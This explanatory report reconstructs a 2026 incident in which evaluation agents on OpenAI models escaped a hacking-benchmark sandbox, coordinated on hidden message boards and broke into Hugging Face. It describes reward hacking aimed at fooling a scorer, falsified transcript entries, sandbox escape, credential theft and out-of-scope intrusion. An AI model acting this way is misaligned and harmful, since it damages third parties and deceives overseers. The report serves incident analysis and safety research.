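# Unintended autonomous hacking by groups of AI models: how it happens and how it is contained

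## AI agents, hacking tests and unintended action

In July 2026, AI agents running on more than one OpenAI model were working on a hacking exercise. OpenAI had meant each to work in isolation, but they found one another, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, and OpenAI describes the actions in its technical report as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the exercise.

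### From model to agent

A model is a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. A running copy of the model becomes an agent when a developer uses software called a harness to give it a task and tools, such as a command line. The harness also sets the agent's instructions and limits. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes its next command based on that output. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A transcript records the whole sequence.

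The loop can run for a long time. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 up to two hours for each of several hundred hacking tasks, and an average run took about 70 minutes and 375 calls to the model. Many copies of one model can also run at once, each as a separate agent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July evaluation, some with budgets that lasted for days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. Agents that exchange information or divide work form a group, whether or not anyone designed them to.

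### Why the safeguards were off

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much it could help an attacker in order to decide which safeguards the product needs. Two kinds of safeguard interfere with that measurement. The first is refusals, in which the model declines to write attack code because of its training. The second is safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material.

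Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2 per cent of cases, and that the agent made no progress towards an attack in the rest. With the filters off, the same model solved 120 tasks. A test with the filters on would therefore have measured the filters rather than the model's ability to hack. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the July evaluation, and OpenAI (2026), its first public statement, also said that the models had "reduced cyber refusals". The news account *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes these refusals as the guardrails that normally prevent a model from writing attack code. Refusals are harder to remove than a filter, and Wang and colleagues still counted 36 of them from GPT-5.4 in runs without filters.

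The settings that measure a model's ability most accurately also make safety depend much more on the isolation of the test environment.

### How ExploitGym works

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. Academic researchers designed it, and AI companies, including OpenAI, provided feedback and access to models. ExploitGym tests whether agents can turn a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) into an exploit (an attack that uses the flaw). Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in application software, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

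In each task, the agent receives the source code of a target program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it does not receive the developers' later fix, which would point to the flaw's root cause. The target runs in its own environment, and the agent can access it only as a user without special permissions. That environment also contains the flag, a secret string that the benchmark generates for the test and that such a user cannot read. To read the flag, the agent must make the target run code with permissions it should not have.

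To pass, an agent must capture the right flag by exploiting the flaw it was given. In the published design, the scorer, the program that automatically decides whether an agent passed, first checks the flag. Another AI agent then reads the full transcript and judges whether the exploit used the given flaw. Wang and colleagues added this second check because real software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one, and because tying the score to one named flaw allows a fair comparison between models. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. When a flag did not count, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. In rarer cases, it had concluded that the given flaw was unusable and begun to search for entirely new ones.

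The conclusion that a task was impossible was probably sometimes right. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task and acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that no agent can solve 30 to 40 per cent of tasks in the intended way, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

OpenAI ran the benchmark on its own infrastructure, and ExploitGym's maintainers did not help operate it, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The instructions told agents to use only the intended vulnerability, and many agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check that they had complied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that the company's scorer, unlike the published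 one, checked only the flag.

### Sandboxes and the ways out of them

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. OpenAI gave each run its own sandbox and controlled the network connections separately from the sandbox itself. Outbound access means any path from a sandbox to the internet, direct or indirect. The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach JFrog Artifactory, a shared internal software store from which agents installed the packages they needed. Artifactory could reach the internet to download those packages, so an agent that found a way to make it fetch something else would have outbound access.

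The service also weakened the separation between agents. Many runs accessed it with the same login, so agents could read what others wrote there. The agents used it as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had approved.

A credential is a password, token or key that a system accepts as proof of permission. The system cannot tell how the holder got it, so a key left in a public file by mistake gives a stranger the same access as its owner. Once the July agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

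The agents also used zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know about when someone first exploits them. No patch exists at that point, so even a fully updated system is open to attack. An out-of-scope action is one taken on systems or data that the task did not authorise the agent to touch, whichever of these methods made it possible.

### Reward hacking

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Much of its later skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the result, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The scorer can only rate what it measures. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.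 The designers wanted it to race, but it earned points by collecting targets, so training reinforced that behavior.

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI points out that developers often want an agent to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to separate wanted shortcuts from unwanted ones in training. The July runs were tests, and a test ordinarily gives the model no reward to learn from, so Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* uses the term "reward-hacking-like evaluation gaming". It lists four conditions that favour this behaviour: a very hard or impossible task, a score that depends only on the final answer, a wide range of tools, and no penalty for harm to outsiders. ExploitGym as OpenAI ran it meets all four, although many agents expected the scorer to examine their method as well.

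Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point out that an agent that could not solve its task would get the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or the scorer caught it cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower its score. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays their point from the magazine Fortune.

Reward hacking and out-of-scope action overlap but are not the same. An agent that captures its flag through a flaw other than the intended one breaks the rules of the test, but stays on the system it was told to attack. Logging in to another company's server is out of scope whether or not it raises the agent's score. In July, acting out of scope did not improve the score, because OpenAI's scorer would already have accepted flags that many agents had worked out days earlier.

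### Three meanings of "multi-model"

OpenAI's first statement attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models", which could suggest that somebody had put a team together. People do combine different models by design. In most of the ExploitGym paper's scoring, for example, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each judged the successful runs, and human reviewers settled the disagreements.

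People also use the term loosely for many copies of one model. OpenAI trains its frontier models to start subagents, assign them parts of a task and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. Because copies share the same training, a tendency that training produces in one is likely to appear in the others.

Models can also interact by accident when agents that nobody has connected use the same infrastructure. They do not have to run at the same time, because one agent can find what another left behind.

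Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased internal research model, which they call HPIM and OpenAI calls IM1, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant all of them to work alone, but they met by accident in the shared package service. There, for instance, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent picked up a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agents formed a multi-model system in the strict sense, a group running on two or more different models. But because nearly all of them ran on the same model, the case is much better evidence about copies of one model working together than about different models doing so.

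### Unintended action, misuse and malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person directs an AI agent at a victim. To the victim, it can look exactly like what happened in July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had identified its source, and the SANS article observes that the moves are the same whether the operator is a human or a model. The difference is in the instructions. The people who ran the July tests asked for an attack on an assigned program through a named flaw, and no human directed the agents to Hugging Face. Many agents did later receive requests and assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues allow that they may have taken these for instructions. That makes it harder to determine why an agent joined in, but it does not mean that a human attacker was behind the operation.

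A malfunction is a part failing to do its job, as when the package service went down under heavy traffic on 4 July. A malfunction can open a way out of a sandbox, but it does not explain why an agent then tries one route after another, keeps what works and builds on it. Malfunctions and this behavior often occur together. OpenAI blames two other incidents, at outside companies that test its models, on test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing capabilities.

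"Unintended" here refers to the intentions of the people who set the task. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. The word does not settle what, if anything, a model intends, or whether OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

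### What each kind of evidence can show

Forensic evidence is the traces an intruder leaves on the systems it enters. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, enough to establish what the agents reached and in what order. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company could not tell which model was behind it. Motive is even harder to determine from such evidence. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents intended to steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' transcripts, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

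Transcripts show what an agent read, what it did and what reasons it gave. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour, and in about 7 per cent of these transcripts agents had falsified some of the recorded commands or outputs, in what appeared to be small trials. The investigators also had to delegate most of the reading, because of the volume, to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

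The training record, which OpenAI holds and has reviewed in hindsight, is the most direct source of evidence about causes. It can show that a behaviour became more common during training and that the scorer rewarded it. Showing that this led to the conduct seen in July would take experiments on the model, which Wijk and colleagues could not query. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

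The Decoder reports that METR has also documented 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Such a collection can show that what happened in July was not an isolated case, but it can't be used to calculate how often such behavior occurs, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing happened and depends partly on what companies choose to disclose.

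Controlled tests come closest to showing cause and effect because researchers can change one condition and hold the rest steady. Anthropic, for example, repeatedly rewarded a model for taking known shortcuts and then found it more likely to break rules in new simulations. How far such results apply to thousands of agents on live systems is a matter of judgement.

The record of isolation and monitoring shows which barriers failed, which alarms went off and how staff responded. It provides much less evidence about barriers that no agent tried to cross. OpenAI has announced stronger sandboxes since July, but a description of their design is evidence of what the company plans, and only determined attempts to break out can show whether they hold.

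## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, reconstructed

OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed the intrusion. OpenAI's account traces the agents outwards from its test environment and covers events up to 20 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, describes how the agents got in and moved through its systems. Wijk and colleagues add the agents' transcripts, mostly for 7 to 13 July. All times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

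### The package service, 26 June to 7 July

The first break-in was into OpenAI's own shared package service. At 20:15 on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service. They had only the ordinary shared login, but the flaw made the service give them a token with administrator rights. Within 22 minutes they had used the token to create new administrator accounts.

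As administrators, the agents could install plugins, and by 29 June they had one that let them run commands on the service. The new accounts also meant that this access would last beyond the run that had gained it. In May, agents in training runs had begun using a message board on the service to trade commands, results and credentials, and agents continued to do so until 4 July.

OpenAI's staff traced some of this activity to ExploitGym on 27 June and let the tests continue. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised account, the plugins and altered settings, and they took the service offline on 5 July. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Three attempts to reach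 outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed that day. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The rebuild dealt with the flaw the agents had used in June, but it could not change the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet route were open.

### Back on the internet, 8 and 9 July

At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached an open-source project's public bug-tracking page. They had again crossed from the sandbox network to the internet through the package service, this time using a different flaw. That afternoon they also set up a new message board there, in a different form from the old one. By the end of the day they were using it to ask one another for public files about OpenAI's tests, which they expected to find on Hugging Face.

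At first the agents could load web pages but could not send anything, according to *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction by Swarm traces from material the agents left in public. To get around that limit, they combined ordinary web services, mainly a link shortener, on which they created almost a million links.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access (full control) to the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The second agent then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

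The agents also gained control of a machine outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put an application for CyberGym, another security benchmark, on the internet without requiring a login. At 03:32 on 9 July, an agent posted to the message board a key and full instructions for breaking into the application. By 08:30 agents were running code there, and by 11:34 they had root access, though they still had to send each command as a separate submission. That restriction ended at 20:16, when two agents opened an interactive session. The agents now had a computer beyond OpenAI's network controls, and one of them later used it to read files and run code at Hugging Face.

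That evening, agents found leaked login details in a public archive of pasted text. The details were for a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Until 13 July, the agents used the account to store credentials, attack files and the output of their requests, which other agents could then collect.

### Into Hugging Face, 10 and 11 July

At 09:41 on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the company's site. It checked that they allowed writing as well as reading, then posted them on the message board. The credentials gave no access to Hugging Face's internal systems, but agents could now upload datasets as account holders, and the company's production servers process what users upload.

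The agents made little progress for the rest of that day. Wijk and colleagues describe them trying to register accounts, requesting access to private datasets and troubleshooting. Hugging Face recovered only 1,135 actions for 10 July, compared with 3,779 for the day before, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent obtained some of a Hugging Face server's own files by uploading a dataset built to make the server return them when it opened the dataset. The files included credentials for Hugging Face's production environment, the live systems behind its public site. The agent had now gone beyond user uploads and reached the company's private data, though it could still only read. The credentials appeared on the message board 26 minutes later. After a second agent reproduced the trick and posted its version, hundreds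 of agents dropped other projects and began uploading malicious datasets of their own.

At 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the first file disclosure, an agent exploited another flaw in the dataset processing to run a command on a Hugging Face server. As far as OpenAI knows, this was the first time one of its agents had run its own commands there. Later that day, an agent on the internal research model installed a small program on the servers that fetched instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and posted the results back to it. This let other agents use the servers without contacting them directly. By 17:58 several servers were reporting back, and in a separate run an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the break-in on another server. That agent obtained temporary credentials for the underlying machine, but the system refused its requests for wider access.

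### From one server to several clusters

Hugging Face runs these servers as workers, separate units of software that share physical or virtual machines called nodes. Kubernetes, a control system, manages the nodes in groups called clusters. An intruder on one worker would need more access to control a node, and more still to control a cluster.

On the evening of 11 July, an agent used a worker's permissions to enter a more privileged program on the same node, and from there gained root access to the node. *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report by the software company Intelliway, puts the time from first foothold to root at 4 hours and 53 minutes. Counted from the first command at 16:07, that would be about 21:00.

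Meanwhile, agents were collecting keys. They had one for Hugging Face's code repositories by 19:32 and one for its corporate VPN, the private network that connects staff to internal systems, by 20:18. Shortly before midnight, an agent read a credential for the tool that manages access to the clusters. The agent used it to list about 54 destinations and gain read-only administrator access to one cluster. Early on 12 July, an agent in a separate but connected cluster started a program with full access to the underlying machine. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

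With access to the cluster, agents could reach the stores where Hugging Face kept other secrets. On 12 July they copied some of these secrets to public locations, and agents in other runs downloaded and decrypted them. One agent used signing material from the production systems to forge an access token, then used the token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. At 22:59 agents connected the hijacked Modal machine to the corporate VPN, which got them past the network protections around the source code. By 00:50 on 13 July they had downloaded private repositories.

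Later on 13 July, agents altered one private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change into the main code. This triggered an automatic test, which the agents used to contact an outside address. The request was closed and its branch deleted, and the change never reached a release or the live service.

### Why the attack faded

Activity peaked on 11 July, when Hugging Face's record shows 7,677 actions, about 44 per cent of the total. The daily count fell to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

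Wijk and colleagues found that a large number of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents trick the scorer, which most of them were trying to do. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* analyses two public repositories where agents stored tools and stolen files, and the uploads to them stop at 01:38 on 12 July. Agents had other places to store files, so this doesn't show exactly when the runs ended, but it is consistent with a sharp drop in the number of runs that night.

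Nobody at OpenAI connected the company's agents with Hugging Face until 20 July, so nobody there had ended the runs to stop the attack. The lull was therefore luck for Hugging Face, and it was incomplete. Agents joined the VPN and took the source code after the coordinators had gone. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents by closing the entry routes, rebuilding the compromised nodes and replacing the stolen credentials. The last action it recovered took place at 14:14 on 13 July.

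### The extent of the damage

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production workers at Hugging Face and had root access to at least one node. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the VPN and the company's internal Slack, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. The agents may not have used all of these credentials, but Swarm traces reports that they searched Slack for information about their evaluation.

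The private data they reached was more limited. OpenAI lists selected rows from private datasets and some private archives. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content involved was challenge solutions in five datasets.

Some of the stolen material then became public because the agents stored and shared it on public websites. SC Media's catalogue of the two repositories lists 544 objects. Its contributors retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. Swarm traces decoded more than 80,000 attack payloads from shortened links that had stayed online for over two months, and found among them Hugging Face keys that the company had revoked in July. The agents encrypted some files before uploading them, but anyone who found the others could have read them.

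Outside Hugging Face, the agents took over the CyberGym customer's environment on Modal, though Modal says they did not breach its platform or the isolation between its customers. At Organization 1, they used one customer's account, and OpenAI found no sign that they affected the organization's systems beyond that account.

Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on its site). It had also checked the software packages and container images it distributes and found them clean. OpenAI later described an agent that had repurposed a public dataset repository to hold private data, so it is safer to take Hugging Face's assurance as covering the content that other users rely on, not every public file on the site. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

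### Leftover keys inside OpenAI, 19 and 20 July

While some agents were at work in Hugging Face's systems, others were attacking OpenAI's. From 9 July, agents tried to replace a trusted container image in the package service with one they controlled, so that the test environment would run it on the target machine. That would have let them complete their task. They succeeded in replacing the image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run the substitute.

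Another attack on the package service had longer-lasting consequences. At 08:46 on 13 July, agents ran code inside the rebuilt service and stole its signing key. The service uses this key to mark access tokens as genuine, so anyone who has it can make tokens the service will accept. The agents forged an administrator token and used it to list the service's users, groups and permissions. They also left the key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the service's storage that was readable without logging in.

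Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found these files. They ran on a third model, also internal, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing as its next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The agents decrypted the stolen key and created a new administrator token for themselves, which the service accepted. They needed only access to the files and a key that still worked, so the earlier agents did not have to be running or to have planned for a successor.

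From there the agents gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster that OpenAI ran in the cloud. On 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal test infrastructure to the internet. In another run, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to escape a container and gain root access to its host machine. At 17:34 an agent captured a flag with a working exploit, which OpenAI records as solving the challenge as intended. Three minutes later, staff responding to an alert from earlier that day began stopping the tests.

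Nobody had yet linked any of this to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face after the company publicly disclosed the intrusion, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI dates that contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July. Time zones could explain the difference.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account. These matches are strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident, because Hugging Face made its findings before it knew whose agents were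 responsible.

The agents had spread inside OpenAI. During the clean-up, in the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards.

### Where the accounts differ

The published timelines agree on the main sequence and mostly on the hour. Several smaller points do not match.

| Point | What the accounts give | Possible explanation |
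|---|---|---|
| Accounts created on 26 June | One in the text of OpenAI's report, two in its table of events | None given |
| New message board on 8 July | First note at 16:01 (OpenAI); first message in the evening (Wijk and colleagues) | Wijk and colleagues reconstructed their times, and may mean a later, main board |
| Start of activity on the Modal machine | 02:28 on 9 July (Hugging Face's first recovered action); 08:30 (OpenAI's first code execution) | Hugging Face's record includes submissions to the benchmark as well as commands |
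| Entry flaws at Hugging Face | Both ran code (Hugging Face, 16 July); one only disclosed files (OpenAI, and Shivam's summary of Hugging Face's later report) | The first statement came out before the analysis was complete |
| Private benchmark material | ExploitGym solutions (Shivam, citing Hugging Face); CyberGym files (OpenAI) | Unclear; agents may have taken both |

The counts of Hugging Face credentials are also easy to confuse. OpenAI's figure of 14 is the number of user credentials that an agent found on 10 July. The two that Hugging Face had already replaced came from the files saved on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues mention the 10 July discovery in their summary of the attack but don't give a number.

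The accounts differ more on how many agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent", while Wijk and colleagues count roughly 700. OpenAI's report describes many agents in separate runs but attributes the main chain of the break-in to one instance of the internal research model. In the transcripts, different agents carried out parts of that chain. Agent 38148c found the credentials and the file-disclosure flaw, and agent JAN183411 was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The transcripts are better evidence on this point because they record each agent's actions separately. Commands from many agents could reach Hugging Face through the same hijacked machine and look like the work of one intruder.

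The accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the data that Wijk and colleagues worked from, could remove non-public information from what they published, and used their findings in its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before it came out, and checking it was outside their remit. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face published lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost entirely text and leaves out the prompt that the agents received. Outsiders can therefore check what happened at Hugging Face more closely than what happened inside OpenAI.

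### What the logs can establish

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from two sets of logs. Investigators could match the agents' own logs, from the hijacked machine on Modal, to commands and benchmark submissions. They then compared these with the logs of Hugging Face's servers, according to the passage quoted by Schneier on Security. Where both sets show the same event, there is little doubt that a command ran, when it ran and which system it reached.

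The animated replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* shows only the 17,613 actions that investigators could recover, so the exact total is uncertain. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of them. Because there were so many records, it also relied on AI models to sort them and to separate real damage from decoy activity, so some of that sorting may be wrong.

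Logs are weakest as evidence that something did not happen. When OpenAI or Hugging Face reports no evidence of tampering, that finding is only as reliable as the records of the system concerned, and Swarm traces found that agents had tried to delete traces of their work. Swarm traces also found the list of shortened links, which Hugging Face's investigators had not known about and which was still online in September. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads behind the links duplicated ones it already had, which suggests that its investigators had missed little of substance.

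## What the agents' transcripts show

Hugging Face's logs record what the intruders did, but not why hundreds of agents with separate tasks took part. The best evidence of why comes from Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning.

### How the investigation worked

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

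The investigation was planned as two days on OpenAI's premises but grew to six, spread between 30 July and 16 August, because the first data was incomplete. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon had about 285. They then tried to trace a random sample of messages from the agents' message board to the agents that wrote them. Most of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the last visit, it searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the main board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. With this larger set, the investigators identified the writer, or the likely writer, of 99 messages in a new sample of 100.

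The investigators' other main source was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, which agents had to split up to post. The investigators pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and they believe they failed to recognise a few thousand more messages.

The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests the typical error was 12 seconds, but estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript could be off by hours.

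### How isolated agents became a group

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. On 8 July it concluded that the task had no intended solution, because the target program threw away the data the flaw was supposed to expose. It had also noticed traces of many other agents in the shared package service. At about 23:00 it left a short request for ideas where those agents could read it.

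Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Many of the messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks.

About five hours earlier, another group of agents had set up a board in a different part of the package service, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. In her personal account of the investigation, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) counts two further boards on the same service and at least two meeting places on the open internet. Agents came up with the same idea several times and one version became popular, so the main board was less of a freak event than its origin in one agent's request suggests.

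About 1,200 agents had used the main board by the end of 13 July, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of those on the board were stuck. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, which make up only 22 per cent of the benchmark, and that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to take part. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents with impossible tasks looked for other versions of the software or for help online, which led them to the package service, where they found the other agents.

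An unsolved task is not quite the same as an impossible one. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40 per cent of tasks are impossible. This is higher than OpenAI's 22 per cent, perhaps because models had passed some of the impossible tasks by exploiting a different flaw, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

In much of the talk on the board, agents were helping one another. The investigators sorted the messages by their wording and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that asked for something. They found only a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in exchange for help. Most of the messages were about ways to cheat. Some agents worked together on the intended solution to a task, which still broke the rule that they should work alone.

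### The check that the agents expected

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent suggested that ExploitGym's flags could be calculated from published information, without attacking the target. Another agent then captured its flag from the target and confirmed that the calculated flag matched. Wijk and colleagues put the time from the first message to this confirmation at under four hours. After that, agents on the board had a way to produce the correct flag for any task.

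The agents kept working because they expected OpenAI's scorer to read their transcripts as well, as the published version does. They called such a scorer "causal". They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they assumed the scorer would look for the flag's first appearance and reject anything that came later. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks.

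OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Their mistake was understandable because their instructions warned that they would fail if they used another route.

Days of collective work, including most of the effort against Hugging Face, therefore went into getting around an obstacle that did not exist. Judging by the transcripts, the attack would probably have happened even if OpenAI had used the published scorer, because the agents believed it was in place and were looking for ways to fool it. If they had known that only the flag counted, they would have had less reason to target Hugging Face, but they could have cheated on the test without anyone noticing.

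### Assignments, holds and vetoes

On the morning of 9 July, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived on the board. It had a much larger budget and also took the name PHASEONE. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent reasoned that it should delegate work instead of doing everything itself, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

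In all of the main projects, agents tried to make a cheat look legitimate. In one, they built easier versions of their target programs and tried to get the test environment to load them in place of the originals. In another, they tried to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts they examined, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

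The second PHASEONE agent was the most prominent coordinator, but the investigators estimate that it sent only about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through another agent. Other agents, notably JAN183411 and LILY, coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into what they called lanes. OpenAI had not put any of these agents in charge, and many newcomers picked a lane themselves and started work.

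Agents also developed customs for managing shared resources. An agent could place a "hold" to ask others to leave a file or system alone, or use a "veto" to block a proposed action. The "owner" of something was the agent responsible for it. These customs sometimes worked well. In one team, a stored program disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

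In other cases, the agents had checks on one another, but the checks did little to restrain them. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another agent found that someone had overwritten shared files despite its hold, so a job it had planned would now run the wrong thing.

New customs spread unevenly. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. On 13 July an agent mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction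 without checking the signature.

Agents could also spread mistakes within the group. Some of their computing environments sometimes restarted, and agents tried to predict the next restart. Other agents on the board quickly disproved one forecast. But several agents believed a later one and brought their plans forward, and the predicted wave of restarts did not happen.

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents used the board to achieve things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. They add that the agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

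### Agents that risked their own tasks

Several projects required an agent to risk ending its own run. For example, to test whether an easier target would load, an agent had to crash the original target, and if no replacement loaded, that agent would almost certainly fail. The second PHASEONE agent assigned recruiters to look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

In an early case on 9 July, one agent urged another to try to force a restart. The second agent volunteered, announced the experiment, and then stopped posting. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The volunteer's transcript ends just after the attempt.

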